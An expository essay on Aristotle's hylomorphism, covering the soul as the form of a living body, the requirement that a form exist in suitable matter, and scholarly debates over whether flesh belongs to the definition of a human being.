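# Suitable Matter, the Severed Hand, and Whether Silicon Could Have a Mind

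## Matter, form and soul

Hylomorphism, from the Greek *hulê* (matter) and *morphê* (form), is Aristotle's doctrine that every physical thing is a compound of matter and form. Aristotle (384–322 BC) first used the pair to explain change in nature and then, as Thomas Ainsworth recounts in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Form vs. Matter* (2016), applied it to many other subjects. In the *Politics* he suggests that a constitution is the form of a city and the citizens are its matter. The application relevant to minds is in *De Anima*, his treatise on the soul, where he says that the soul is the form of a living body and the body is the soul's matter.

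Aristotle also held that a form can exist only in matter suited to it, and that a hand cut from its body is a hand only in name. Anyone who takes the doctrine seriously and wonders whether a silicon machine could have a mind needs to know what these two claims imply, which is hard to work out without knowing what Aristotle means by matter, form and soul. He doesn't mean quite what a modern reader expects by any of these terms.

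### How things come to be

Aristotle agreed with the earlier philosopher Parmenides that nothing comes from nothing. He also thought it obvious that new things, such as houses, statues, oak trees and people, come into existence all the time. He used the distinction between matter and form to reconcile these two beliefs.

When Socrates learns to play the flute, Aristotle finds three factors in the change: Socrates, who is there throughout; his initial lack of musical skill; and the skill he acquires, which Aristotle calls a form. Nothing has come from nothing, because Socrates was there from the start. But Socrates cannot have been there before his own birth, so something else must underlie that change, which Aristotle calls matter. In the *Physics*, he defines matter as the primary thing underlying each object, from which the object comes to be and which persists in the result.

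Aristotle's favourite illustration is a bronze sphere. The bronze is the matter, sphericity is the form, and the object on the smith's bench is the compound of the two. In the *Metaphysics* (the Internet Classics Archive has an English text), he argues that the smith makes the bronze sphere by bringing the shape into the metal, but makes neither the bronze nor sphericity itself.

Aristotle supports this with a regress argument. Whatever is made is made out of something. So if the smith also had to make the form, he would have to give some further matter a further form, which he would also have to make, and so on without end. Both matter and form must therefore already be available when something is made. A living thing gets its form from its parent, which is what Aristotle means when he repeatedly says that man begets man.

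Passing away is the reverse of coming to be. When a bronze sphere is melted, the sphere is gone but the bronze remains. Aristotle even identifies matter with the capacity for either outcome, writing that whatever nature or art produces is capable of being and of not being, "and this capacity is the matter in each."

Matter and form therefore correspond to a second pair of terms, potentiality and actuality. The lump of bronze is *potentially* a sphere, and the form makes it *actually* one. The bronze could also have stayed a lump or become a lamp. It is much harder to make sense of the idea that the matter of a living body could likewise have lacked its form or taken on a different one.

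### From the sphere to the axe

A thing's form is what it is to be that thing. The sphere example explains change well, but it misleadingly suggests that a form is a shape. As Ainsworth points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a statue can have exactly the shape of a human being, but it is not one, because it cannot think, perceive, eat or grow. The form of anything with a function has more to do with what the thing can do than with its shape.

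The Oxford philosopher J. L. Ackrill set the cases side by side in a paper that later work on the subject keeps coming back to. Ackrill (1972), in *Aristotle's Definitions of Psuche* (*psuche* is the Greek word for soul), gives these examples, here in a slightly different order and wording:

| Matter | Form | Compound |
|---|---|---|
| bronze | sphericity | a bronze sphere |
| bread and cheese | the way they are put together | a sandwich |
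| bricks and timber | the power to give shelter | a house |
| wood and iron | the power to chop | an axe |
| body | soul | an animal |

Partway down the middle column, the forms listed change from shapes to powers. An axe's form, for example, is its *power* to chop, which is different from the chopping it does when someone swings it. An axe hanging in a shed is still an axe because it still has that power.

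Ackrill needed this point to answer the philosopher David Wiggins, who had taken chopping to be the form of the axe. Wiggins proposed that Aristotle would do best to treat the soul as something that flesh and bones *make up*, in the way they make up a person. Ackrill replied that wood and iron make up an axe because they have the power to chop, and that it would be nonsense to say they make up the power. Likewise, a body makes up a man because it has a soul, and a man is not a soul, just as an axe is not an ability. Ackrill concedes that Aristotle lets "man" stand for the form alone in a few passages, but Aristotle's ordinary usage is consistent. So asking whether a body has a soul, in Aristotle's sense, means asking about the body's powers, not whether it contains some further object.

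A power depends on how a thing is built. An axe, for example, can chop because its head is hard and its edge is thin. Ackrill doubts that Aristotle would have thought two things could differ in their powers without a difference in their material make-up to explain it. So an account of a thing's abilities must also include its material.

Aristotle himself makes the other qualification. He says that if an axe were a natural body, being an axe would be its soul. But an axe is not a natural body, and it has no soul, because souls belong to natural bodies that have a source of motion and rest in themselves.

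### The soul as a first actuality

*Psuche* covers far more than "mind" does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology* (2000) describes it as a general principle of life, so Aristotle's psychology includes plants. A plant has a soul because it feeds itself and grows. Animals also perceive, at least by touch, and human beings think as well. Sorabji (1974), in *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, stresses that these capacities form a unity, in which the lowest can exist without the higher ones but not the other way round. Aristotle says that among perishable things, whatever can reason has all the other capacities too. The soul (sometimes called psychological form in this report) is therefore the form of a living body, that is, its powers to feed itself, perceive, move or think.

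In *De Anima II.1*, Aristotle argues that the soul is a form by ruling out two other candidates, matter and the compound of matter and form. A living body is a compound, and the soul is not a living body, so the soul is not the compound. Nor is it the matter, because the body is what has life, and the soul belongs to the body. The *De Anima II 1 Commentary* reconstructs the argument in roughly this way and fairly notes that it relies on premises Aristotle does not defend there, such as the premise that the soul belongs to a subject in a way the body does not.

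He then defines the soul in general as "the first actuality of an organic natural body." The commentary illustrates "first actuality" with someone who is able to learn set theory. Once she has learned it, she knows Russell's paradox even while asleep, though she thinks about it only now and then. Knowing the paradox is a first actuality, because it fulfils her earlier ability to learn. Thinking about it is a second actuality, because it exercises the knowledge she has.

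Sight works the same way. An animal in a dark room has sight though it sees nothing. Having sight is the first actuality of the eye, and seeing is the second. Aristotle says that if an eye were a whole animal, sight would be its soul, and that an eye that has lost its sight is an eye in name only. He counts the soul as a first actuality because an animal has a soul as long as it is alive, even while it sleeps.

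Ackrill explains that "potentiality" covers two different things. Unworked bronze is potentially a statue, and that potentiality ends once the statue exists. The power to see, however, remains while the eye sees, since seeing is the exercise of that power. The soul is therefore an actuality in relation to the matter, and a power in relation to the activities of living. Aristotle makes both comparisons, and a reader who confuses them will think he contradicts himself.

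"Organic" is also misleading to modern readers, because here it comes from the Greek *organon*, meaning a tool, and has nothing to do with carbon. An organic body is one equipped with working organs. Aristotle counts even a plant's roots as organs, since they take in food as a mouth does. Some scholars think he also means that the body as a whole is the soul's tool. According to the commentary, the two senses are compatible, since a tool fit for several tasks will have parts fit for each.

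If the soul is the form of a body, it cannot normally exist without one, just as the roundness of a particular bronze sphere cannot remain after the bronze melts. Aristotle accepts this, but he allows a possible exception for thought. He says that some parts of the soul may be separable if they are not the actualities of any body. About reason in particular, he says that nothing is yet evident, though it seems to be a different kind of soul. The claim that the mind is the form of a body is therefore securely Aristotelian for perception and desire, but less so for the intellect.

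### The levels of matter in an animal

An animal's matter, its body, is obviously more complex than a simple stuff like bronze, though the discussion so far has treated it as one. Aristotle thinks matter comes in levels, and a hand shows how they fit together.

In Aristotle's account, an animal's body is ultimately made of earth, air, fire and water. Each element has two of four basic qualities: fire is hot and dry, air hot and wet, water cold and wet, earth cold and dry. The elements combine in various ratios to form flesh, bone and sinew. These make up a hand, and hands, eyes, a heart and other parts make up the body. Krizan (2025), in *Aristotle’s Compositional Hierarchy in Parts of Animals II 1, 646a12-24*, reconstructs this hierarchy from three passages in the biological works, one of which gives this account of the hand.

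Aristotle calls flesh and bone uniform parts, meaning that every portion of them is the same stuff as the whole. A piece of flesh cut in two becomes two pieces of flesh. Bronze is also uniform in this sense, but a hand or a face is not, because cutting one in half does not produce two hands or two faces.

The levels also show that "matter" is a relative term, always the matter *of* something. In a passage of the *Physics* available at the Logos Library, Aristotle says that matter is to a substance as bronze is to a statue or wood to a bed. A house consists of bricks, the bricks consist of clay, and the clay has a matter of its own. A thing's *proximate matter* is what it is most immediately made of. The proximate matter of a hand is flesh, sinew and bone, and that of an animal is its organic body. Earth and water are also part of an animal's matter, but at levels so remote that Aristotle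 refuses to call earth potentially a man. He says it would first have to become seed, and perhaps even that is not enough.

Although an animal's organs are built from its uniform parts, Aristotle says in *On the Parts of Animals* that the uniform parts exist for the sake of the organs, because organs such as the eye and the hand carry out the body's activities.

Scholars still disagree about the middle of the ladder. Several interpreters have thought that living flesh is the same material as the flesh of a corpse, with a function added. Krizan argues that the two also differ in physical structure, so the stuff left in a corpse belongs one level down, with stone and gold. She also notes in passing that some uniform stuffs, including gold, may lack the dispositions needed to make an organism. The disagreement affects whether "flesh" means a material that could in principle turn up anywhere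 or one that exists only in a working body. It also bears on the old difficulty that a living body, unlike the bronze, seems never to exist without its form.

### Which bodies can have a mind

Aristotle complains in *De Anima* II.2 that earlier thinkers fitted the soul into a body without saying which body, or what sort. He holds that a thing cannot take on just any form, and that each form comes about in what is potentially such a thing, "that is, in its appropriate matter" (translation of *De Anima II.1* and the chapters after it). The *De Anima II 1 Commentary* gives the example of a paper clip, which could not perceive because it has no sense organs. The proper matter requirement is the claim that a form can exist only in matter suited to it. It applies to tools as well as animals, since nobody can make a saw out of wool.

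If a mind is the form of a body, then under the proper matter requirement only a suitable body can have one. Two readings of the requirement differ on what makes a body suitable. On the *stuff reading*, a form such as a mind requires a particular material, such as flesh. On the *disposition reading*, it requires only matter with certain physical powers, whatever that matter is made of.

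## Why a form needs suitable matter

Aristotle first argues that a soul needs a suitable body while attacking reincarnation. The Pythagoreans told stories in which a soul moves at death into another creature's body, and *Body and Soul in Aristotle*, by Sorabji, mentions that the philosopher Empedocles believed he had once been a bush. In *De Anima* I.3, Aristotle calls it absurd that "any soul could be clothed upon with any body" (in the English translation on Ellopos), a complaint about his predecessors that he repeats in II.2. He compares this to supposing that a carpenter's skill could enter a flute, since a soul needs its own body just as a craft needs its own tools.

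Aristotle's reason is that the soul moves the body and the body moves in response, and one thing can act on another only if their natures fit together. A carpenter with only a flute can't cut a board, however skilled he is, because a flute has no cutting edge. The comparison is imperfect because a carpenter exists apart from his tools and can borrow someone else's, which is roughly how the Pythagoreans thought of souls and bodies. On Aristotle's own theory, a soul is more like an axe's power to chop, which can't be transferred from one axe to another.

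Aristotle has a better argument in II.2, because by then he has defined the soul as the actuality of a body that is potentially alive. The *De Anima II 1 Commentary* explains the underlying principle that nothing can make a thing actually F unless the thing is already potentially F. Lessons can make a child musical because children can learn music, but they can't make a chair musical. Likewise, a soul can be the actuality only of a body that is capable of living.

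The claim that a form needs suitable matter risks being trivial, as the commentary notes, because the principle of life obviously can't be the form of something that can't live. The commentary answers that Aristotle means more than bare possibility, since he thinks each activity of life needs particular physical structures, which most bodies lack. That seems right, but the phrase "appropriate matter" doesn't specify which matter is appropriate. Here it helps to look at passages where Aristotle starts with a job and works out what material could do it, as he does most fully for saws and axes.

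### From the job to the material

In *Metaphysics* Book VIII (also called Book H), chapter 4, Aristotle discusses how far a product depends on its material. A carpenter can turn the same wood into a chest or a bed. But some products need a different material from others. Nobody could make a saw out of wool or wood, and Aristotle adds that more skill wouldn't help, because the obstacle is the material. He then says that people can sometimes make the same thing from different materials, with the craft as the common factor.

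In *Physics* II.9, Aristotle gives the general reason why wool fails. He introduces hypothetical necessity, the necessity of a means given an end, with the example of a wall. He rejects the view that a wall has its structure because heavy stones naturally sink to the bottom, earth settles on top of them, and wood, the lightest, ends up highest. A wall couldn't exist without materials that behave in these ways, he says, but they don't explain why it exists, which is to shelter and protect things. Heavy stones don't produce a wall by themselves, but if there is going to be a wall, there has to be something heavy and solid at the bottom.

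Aristotle contrasts this with geometry, where the result follows necessarily from the starting point. Given what a straight line is, the angles of a triangle must add up to two right angles. When a thing exists for an end, the end requires certain things to be there first. He says a saw must be iron if it is to do a saw's work, but a pile of iron doesn't guarantee a saw.

Taken by itself, that last remark sounds like the stuff reading. But Aristotle gives a fuller version in *On the Parts of Animals* I.1, this time about an axe. If an axe is to split wood it must be hard, and if it is hard it must be bronze or iron. Here a physical property, hardness, comes between the work and the metal, and two metals have it. The iron in the *Physics* is probably shorthand for the same reasoning. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

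1. To be a thing of a certain kind is to be able to do the work of that kind. An axe is something that can split wood.
2. Nothing can do that work unless its matter has certain physical powers. The head of an axe has to be hard enough to go through wood without crumpling.
3. Only some materials have those powers. Bronze and iron have them, and wool and wax don't.
4. So if there is to be a thing of that kind, its matter must be one of those materials.

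The first premise is Aristotle's general view that a thing's function defines it, which the commentary traces through several of his works. The premise about powers introduces hypothetical necessity. Unlike those two, the premise about which materials have the powers is empirical, since people find out by trying materials.

This affects how strong each "must" in the argument is. An axe must be hard because of what splitting wood involves, and no new discovery could change that. It must be bronze or iron only if no other material is hard enough, and the list of suitable materials has grown since Aristotle's day. Some modern kitchen knives, for example, have ceramic blades. They add a material to the list without refuting Aristotle's argument about cutting tools.

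The axe also shows that one thing may need several kinds of matter. Its handle should be light and slightly springy, so wood suits the handle but not the head. Aristotle says much the same about hands in *On the Parts of Animals* II.1. A hand has to press on things and grasp them, which takes different powers. Some parts of the body need to be soft and others hard, and some need to stretch while others bend. No single uniform part can do all of this, so a hand consists of bone, sinew and flesh. He explains the presence of each material by what it can do.

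A defender of the stuff reading can reply that, for Aristotle, a material is little more than its powers. He distinguishes the elements by hot, cold, wet and dry, and in *Meteorology* IV he sorts uniform stuffs by a long list of dispositions, such as whether they melt, bend, snap, burn or take an impression. If a function needed every disposition of flesh, only flesh could perform it, and the stuff reading and the disposition reading would agree. How far they differ therefore depends on how many of a material's powers a function needs. Splitting wood needs only a few, so more than one metal will do. It's less clear how many perception needs, and Aristotle's answer differs from one sense to another.

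### The eye

Sight is Aristotle's clearest case. In *De Sensu*, a short treatise on the senses, he agrees with the earlier philosopher Democritus that the inside of the eye is water. But he says the eye sees because the water is transparent, not because it is water. Air is transparent too, and he thinks the eye contains water instead only because water is denser and easier to keep in place.

Aristotle thinks the inside of the eye has to be transparent because perceiving doesn't take place at the eye's surface, so light has to get further in. As evidence he mentions soldiers who suffer a sword cut across the temple that severs the passages of the eye. They experience a sudden darkness, as if a lamp had gone out. He also says the white of the eye is fatty to keep the water in the eye from freezing.

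Much of this physiology is out of date, but the reasoning follows the same steps as the axe argument. An eye is something that can see. Seeing requires matter that lets light through and stays where it is. Water does both, so the eye contains water. Aristotle goes a little further here than he does with the axe, because he says that another material, air, is also transparent. He returns to the point in *De Anima* III.1 (*On the Soul* in J. A. Smith's translation). Colour reaches the eye through both air and water, and he says that an animal with only one of the two in its sense organ would still perceive what comes through either.

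Sorabji takes Aristotle to mean that the transparent jelly in the eye literally takes on the colour of whatever the animal sees. Cohen (1992), in *Hylomorphism and Functionalism*, points out that even if Aristotle did think this, his theory of the soul wouldn't depend on it. The reddening of the jelly would be the *matter* of seeing red, and an Aristotelian could replace that account of the matter with a better one. This is a fair defence, and it fits well with the remark about air in *De Sensu*, where Aristotle himself distinguishes what the inside of the eye has to do from the material that happens to do it.

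### Touch, and why plants feel nothing

Touch is more complicated, because Aristotle describes its organ in two ways and may have changed his mind about it. In *On the Parts of Animals* he says that animals feel with their flesh or, in creatures without flesh such as insects and squid, with an analogous part. Cohen takes remarks like this to show sympathy for the idea that different materials can support the same psychological state. They do count against the claim that only flesh can feel. But the analogues Aristotle lists are not very different from flesh, since all of them are living animal tissue.

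In *De Anima* II.11, Aristotle argues that flesh is only the medium of touch, as air is the medium of sight, and that the real organ lies deeper in the body. An object placed directly on the eye can't be seen, so if flesh were the organ of touch, an object placed directly on it shouldn't be felt. He also proposes stretching a thin membrane tightly over the skin. A person would still feel an object as soon as it touched the membrane, although the membrane clearly isn't what feels it. If the membrane grew onto the body, the feeling would come even faster. So something other than flesh can pass contact on, which is at least part of what flesh does in touch, but this doesn't show what the inner organ must be made of.

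Aristotle describes one condition that the organ has to meet when he explains why plants can't feel. A plant has a soul, and it warms up in the sun and cools down at night, but it doesn't feel warm or cold. In II.12, he says this is because a plant has no "mean," so heat only makes it warmer, as it would any other body.

Aristotle uses "mean" for a state between two extremes. People don't notice an object exactly as warm as their hand, but they notice one that is hotter or colder. Aristotle infers that whatever does the perceiving must be between hot and cold, so that it can respond to a difference in either direction. An organ that was already as hot as possible couldn't register heat. He thinks the same about hard and soft, and about wet and dry.

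He connects this condition with matter in III.13, where he argues that an animal's body couldn't consist of a single element such as fire or air. All animals have touch, partly because they need it to find food. They live on things that are dry, wet, hot or cold, which are the qualities touch perceives, as he says in *De Anima II.1* and the chapters after it. The organ of touch must be able to receive all of these, but each element is already at one extreme of heat or cold and of wetness or dryness. So neither the organ of touch nor the body of any animal can consist of a single element.

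This also explains why nobody can feel anything with their hair. Aristotle thinks hair and bone consist mainly of earth, and he says plants have no sensation for the same reason. So when he says that plants lack a mean, he seems to be talking at least partly about what they are made of. According to the *Meteorology*, bronze and gold are mostly water, so presumably neither could be an organ of touch either, because they lack the right balance and not just because they aren't flesh.

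How far we can rely on this depends on what the mean is. If it is a physical balance of hot and cold, wet and dry, then Aristotle has named an ordinary property that materials might have or lack. But some scholars think the capacity to perceive can't be explained in such terms, most notably Myles Burnyeat, who according to Cohen denies that Aristotelian perception needs any physiological change. A physical balance wouldn't be enough for touch in any case, because a lukewarm stone lies between hot and cold, and there's no reason to think it feels anything. At most, the balance is one of the powers that the matter of touch must have.

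### Three strengths of the requirement

The claim that a form needs suitable matter can mean at least three things:

- **Some matter.** The form has to be in matter of one kind or another.
- **Matter with the right powers.** The form has to be in matter that can do the work the form involves. This is the disposition reading.
- **This very stuff.** The form has to be in one particular material. This is the stuff reading.

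Aristotle accepts the weakest claim for the soul in general. In II.2 he approves of people who think that the soul is not a body but doesn't exist without one. But he must mean more than this by the proper matter requirement, because the Pythagoreans he is attacking could agree that every soul is in some body and still hold that it could be any body.

The two passages that state the requirement most directly don't settle which of the stronger claims Aristotle accepts. "Appropriate matter" in II.2 could mean matter with the right powers or one right material. The carpentry comparison in I.3 suggests the first reading, since something is a carpenter's tool because of what it can do, but Aristotle doesn't develop it. The wool saw in the *Metaphysics* shows only that some materials won't work, which is true on both readings, although the remark about making the same thing from different materials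 is hard to reconcile with a general rule of one material for each form.

Only the passages where Aristotle gives a reason for the material decide between the readings. He says that an axe must be bronze or iron because it must be hard, and that the water in the eye serves because it is transparent, which supports the disposition reading for axes and eyes. The argument against single-element bodies also supports it, since it depends on what an organ of touch must be able to receive. The evidence about touch is weaker, however. Aristotle says that different animals use flesh or something analogous, but apart from the mean he doesn't say which property makes both suitable.

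The best evidence in these texts for the stuff reading is the statement in the *Physics* that a saw must be iron, but the parallel passage about the axe weakens this evidence considerably. Human beings may be a special case, since Aristotle elsewhere asks whether their flesh is as irrelevant to what they are as bronze is to a circle.

The disposition reading might still be very demanding. Cohen observes that examples like bronze statues make the relation between matter and form look too simple, and that in more complex cases a form "carries with it many material requirements." An axe has one job, but an animal has many, and its matter has to be suitable for all of them at once. According to Aristotle, any mortal thing that perceives must also feed itself, so its body has to be able to take in food, grow and maintain itself as well as respond to light or heat. Very few materials may meet all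 these requirements, so someone could accept the disposition reading and still think that, in practice, only something a lot like flesh will do.

But the need for nutrition is itself a case of hypothetical necessity. The *De Anima II 1 Commentary* explains that Aristotle can't think perception without nutrition is strictly impossible, and that his argument is about what a mortal creature needs to achieve its ends. An animal that couldn't feed itself wouldn't live long enough for its senses to be useful. So the length of the list depends partly on the kind of perceiver and how it stays in existence.

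### The exception for intellect

So far the argument has covered powers that have organs. Aristotle says in *De Anima* III.4 that intellect, the power by which human beings think and understand, has no organ. Magee (2003), in *Unmixing the Intellect*, finds three arguments for this in the chapter, all of which compare intellect with the senses.

The most important difference between the senses and the intellect is what each can know. A sense organ limits what the sense can perceive. Eyes can't detect sounds, for example, and an organ that already has a quality of its own will have trouble receiving that quality from outside. But people can think about anything, so Aristotle concludes that the intellect can't be mixed with the body. If it were, it would be hot or cold, or would have an organ as the senses do.

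Aristotle also points out that very intense objects overwhelm the senses. After a deafening noise we struggle to hear anything quiet, whereas understanding something very difficult makes easier things easier to think about. His remaining argument relies on the distinction between a thing and its essence, such as between some flesh and what it is to be flesh. The senses perceive material things through organs that are themselves made of the elements. Intellect grasps essences, which differ from the material things that have them, and he takes this to show that intellect is separate from matter too.

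The argument about the range of thought requires a large assumption, that thinking of something is very much like perceiving it and that the thinker takes on the thing's form in a way a material organ would obstruct. Someone with a warm head can think about cold weather, and it isn't clear why the warmth should interfere. One objection to the argument about intensity is that people do get tired after thinking hard, though Aristotle could reply that the body gets tired, and that thinking depends on the body in some way.

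Scholars disagree about how separate from the body Aristotle takes the intellect to be. Magee reports Michael Wedin's view that intellect has no specific organ but still depends on bodily structures, as a higher-level organisation of the whole person. Magee rejects this view and thinks the text clearly makes intellect separate in a stronger sense. Cohoe, in *Living Without a Soul*, also reads Aristotle as holding that human thinking isn't done through a body, and discusses a passage from *On the Parts of Animals* that fits this reading. There Aristotle worries that if natural science studied the intellect, it would have to study everything the intellect can understand, which is everything there is, so he suggests that natural science leave out that part of the soul.

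If intellect has no organ, the argument from function to matter doesn't apply to it. The argument's second premise was that a thing's work requires matter with certain physical powers, as an axe needs hardness to split wood and an eye needs transparency to see. If no part of the body does the thinking, there is no organ to have such a power. Aristotle also believes in beings that think but have no bodies, such as the divine mover of the heavens. According to Cohoe, he doesn't think these beings have souls, because a soul is a principle that gives life to a natural body. Human intellect does count as part of a soul, because it is a capacity by which a living human being thinks.

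Human thinking may still need suitable matter indirectly, because it needs images. Near the beginning of *De Anima*, Aristotle says that if thinking is a kind of imagination, or can't happen without it, then thinking can't happen without a body. In III.7, he says that the soul never thinks without an image. In his treatise on memory, he compares this to drawing a diagram. Someone proving a theorem about triangles draws a triangle of a definite size, although the size makes no difference to the proof. In the same way, a person thinking about something that has no size still pictures something with a size.

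Images, in turn, come from perception. Aristotle describes imagination as a kind of movement that results from actual perceiving, and perceiving requires organs made of suitable matter. Sorabji says in *Body and Soul in Aristotle* that all human thinking, unlike divine thinking, involves a physiological process. So a human being who thinks needs a body that can perceive, and everything Aristotle says about transparent eyes and balanced organs of touch applies to that body.

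Aristotle holds that no part of the body carries out one kind of thinking, though that thinking needs images the body provides. This dependence is weaker than the eye's dependence on its water, which takes part in seeing. He therefore has an account of what matter must be like in order to see, but not of what it would have to be like in order to think.

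## Whether flesh belongs to the definition of a human being

We can say what an axe or an eye does without mentioning iron or water, but it's less obvious that we can say what a human being is without mentioning flesh. Aristotle discusses this in *Metaphysics* Book VII, chapter 11 (cited as Z.11), where he asks which parts of a thing belong to its form and which belong only to the compound of form and matter. He thinks that a definition states the form, and so that we can't define a thing until we know which of its parts are matter.

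If flesh is part of the human form, nothing without flesh can be human, and the stuff reading is correct for at least one kind of mind. Scholars have drawn opposite conclusions from the chapter, so it helps to go through it in order.

### If every circle were bronze

Circles occur in bronze, stone and wood. Since a circle can exist without any one of these materials, Aristotle infers that none of them is part of what a circle is. He then supposes that every circle anyone had ever seen was bronze. Bronze would still be no part of the form, he says, but people would find it hard to separate the two in thought.

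A form that occurs in several materials doesn't require any particular one of them, but a form that has only ever occurred in one material may or may not require it. We can tell that a circle needn't be bronze because its definition (every point on the edge is equally far from the centre) doesn't mention metal, but nobody has such a neat definition of a human being.

Aristotle next considers human beings, whose form always appears in flesh and bones "and parts of this kind." He asks whether these are also parts of the form and its definition.

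### A question mark

In W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle answers his own question, "No, they are matter." We can't separate the human form from flesh in thought, but only because we never find that form in anything else. Circles would be in the same position if every circle were bronze.

Montgomery Furth's translation, which Cohen compares with Ross's in an appendix, continues the question instead: "Or not, but matter …?" In this version, Aristotle has only raised the possibility that flesh is like bronze, and he could still reject it.

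The Greek words fit both versions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, punctuation marks are a later invention, so nobody can be certain which version Aristotle intended. One online edition of Aristotle prints the Greek sentence with a question mark, next to Ross's "No."

Meister (2020), in *Aristotle on the Purity of Forms in Metaphysics Z.10–11*, argues that the question mark makes little difference. Aristotle often asks a double question to affirm its second half, and Meister lists examples from several of his works. Similarly, an English speaker who asks "Is that a burglar, or is it just the cat?" usually thinks it's the cat. Meister adds that in these two chapters Aristotle treats flesh and bones as what a human being perishes into, and that even his opponents shouldn't count flesh and bones, understood this way, as parts of the form. This is a good argument about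 the sentence, but Aristotle says more about the human case afterwards.

Even Ross's "No" means only that the human form doesn't include flesh, not that a human being could exist without it. Aristotle says, for example, that all human beings are necessarily capable of laughter, but he doesn't make this capacity part of their essence. Flesh might likewise always accompany the human form without being part of it.

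Cohen thinks Aristotle surely didn't expect to find the human form in anything but flesh and bones, but could conceive of this "at some abstract level" because he defines things by what they do. Mié (2024) disagrees with this sort of reading in *Purism Without Multiple Realizability and the Definitional Constraints of Form and Compounds*. He also thinks forms are pure, meaning they contain no matter, but argues that we understand this purity better if we reject multiple realizability, the idea that the same form can occur in different materials.

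### Taking away too much

Aristotle next says that it's unclear when a form is separable in this way, and that this has made some people doubtful even about circles and triangles. They think that lines and continuous space are only the matter of a triangle, as flesh is the matter of a human being, so they leave them out of the definition and reduce everything to numbers. They say that a line has the same definition as the number two, presumably because two points fix a line.

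Aristotle objects that very different things would then have the same form. A pair of oxen is also two, but it isn't a line. He says that if people keep removing whatever looks like matter, everything will end up being one thing.

Aristotle concludes that removing the matter from everything is "useless labour," because some things are a certain form in a certain matter, or certain parts in a certain state. The first description suggests that the kind of matter is important, and the second that the condition of the parts is what counts. Interpreters disagree about which description he needs for human beings.

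### The mistake of Socrates the Younger

Aristotle then criticises a comparison that Socrates the Younger used to make about animals. This Socrates, a namesake of the famous one, has a large speaking part in Plato's *Statesman*. Aristotle doesn't spell out the comparison, but he says it makes people think that a human being could exist without his parts, as a circle can exist without bronze. He calls this a mistake because an animal is a perceptible thing, so its definition must mention movement and therefore parts in a certain state. He adds that a hand is part of a human being only when it can do its work.

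This criticism can mean either that a human being needs flesh or that a human being needs material parts that can perform their functions, whatever those parts are made of.

Cohen defends the working-parts reading. The comparison with a circle is misleading because it suggests that a human being, like a geometer's circle, doesn't have to be in any perceptible matter at all. Cohen supports this with a passage in *Metaphysics* VI.1, where Aristotle says that things we can't define without mentioning change always have matter. Aristotle contrasts them with concavity, which we can define without any perceptible matter, not just without a particular *kind* of it. Cohen also points to Aristotle's remark that a hand has to be able to do its work. If Aristotle were insisting on flesh, we would expect him to say that a hand has to consist of flesh and bone. In the previous chapter, Aristotle had already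 said that a good definition of any bodily part mentions its function.

The best case for the flesh reading starts with the word "parts." Aristotle complains that a certain comparison makes people think a human being can exist without his parts. He could well mean flesh and bones, since the parts he named when he introduced the human case were flesh, bones and others like them. The comparison also seems to be the one he described a few lines earlier, between the flesh of a human being and the bronze of a statue. If flesh were as irrelevant to a human being as bronze is to a statue, the comparison would be a good one, but Aristotle says it's bad. Cohen admits that this is a difficulty for him.

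A defender of the flesh reading can also use the example of the hand. Meister notes that in the biological works flesh has a function of its own, so a body whose parts all work might have to include working flesh. But if flesh belongs in the definition because of its function, we can ask what that function is and whether something else could perform it, which brings us back to the disposition reading.

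The working-parts reading seems better on balance because it fits Aristotle's argument from movement. That argument can show only that a human being needs whatever movement requires, such as joints that bend and sinews that pull. It doesn't show that only flesh and bone can do this. Still, the working-parts reading fits the comparison with bronze awkwardly, so the flesh reading remains a serious option.

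Meister deals with the awkwardness differently. He thinks Aristotle defines the same human being in two ways. The metaphysician considers a human being only as something that has a form, and so leaves out the matter, while the natural scientist considers a human being as something with both form and matter, and includes both. Only the metaphysician's definition counts as one in the strict sense. The scientist's definition refers to kinds of matter, not the particular flesh of some individual, and Meister thinks it should ultimately refer to working parts such as hands. Mié and Mittelmann, in *Defining Material Substance*, similarly hold that forms have only formal parts, while compounds must meet requirements of their own.

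This would explain why Aristotle seems to leave matter out at the start of Z.11 and then demand it a few lines later. But as Meister concedes, Aristotle never says he is switching from one kind of definition to the other. Meister has to infer the switch from small changes of wording, which weakens the proposal.

### Snub and concave

Other scholars think that matter belongs in the form. They rely on an example Aristotle uses in several works, the difference between "concave" and "snub." Many things can be concave, and Aristotle's examples include bandy legs as well as noses. But only a nose can be snub, because snubness is concavity in a nose.

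In *Physics* II.2 Aristotle says that the forms of natural things are like the snub. A *matter-involving form* is one whose definition mentions the kind of matter it must be in, as the definition of snubness mentions noses. In *Aristotle's Hylomorphism*, Peramatzis frames the issue as whether a form's relation to its matter is accidental or essential.

Those who think the human form involves matter often have something other than flesh in mind. Meister reports that Terence Irwin and Jennifer Whiting include working organs in the form, and that Peramatzis includes material features, such as having living hands that work. Another of Peramatzis's examples is consisting of a bulky mass that is malleable and can solidify, and more than one material has those dispositions. So someone can think that forms are matter-involving and still accept the disposition reading.

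One argument for matter-involving forms is that natural things change, and only things with matter can change. Human beings fall when unsupported, and Aristotle would explain this by the earth and water in them. If the human form is supposed to explain how human beings behave, perhaps it must involve earth and water too. But stones also fall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy in effect points out, so it isn't clear that the *human* form should explain falling.

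The encyclopedia gives a similar answer for behaviour that belongs to a single kind of animal. All ducks waddle, but waddling isn't part of a duck's function. In a world like ours, anything that does what a duck has to do will waddle. Hypothetical necessity again explains the behaviour without making it part of the duck's form.

### The endless nose

Aristotle himself noticed that words like "snub" are hard to define. Lau (2013), in *Materiate Paronymy and the Logical Puzzle of Metaphysics Z.5*, sets out his puzzle, following an earlier reconstruction by Michael Ferejohn. In simplified form, it goes like this:

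1. A snub nose is the same thing as a concave nose.
2. "Snub" can't just mean "concave," because a leg can be concave but can't be snub. So suppose that "snub" means "concave nose."
3. Then "snub nose" means "concave nose nose."
4. But a concave nose is a snub nose, so "concave nose nose" becomes "snub nose nose." This contains the word "snub" again, and we can go on adding noses forever.

Ferejohn's solution is to mention the matter only with an adjective. Aristotle says we should call a statue "brazen" and not "bronze," and in the same way the definition of "snub" could contain "in-nosed" and not "nose." Lau objects that if we also rewrite "snub nose" this way, the endless series of "nose" just becomes an endless series of "nasally."

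He suggests that "snub" means "nasally concave," while "snub nose" still means "concave nose." The word "nasally" then only limits what "concave" applies to, so the phrase doesn't mention a nose twice. This seems right, and ordinary words work the same way. "Blond" means something like "pale yellow, of hair," but nobody thinks "blond hair" means "pale yellow hair hair."

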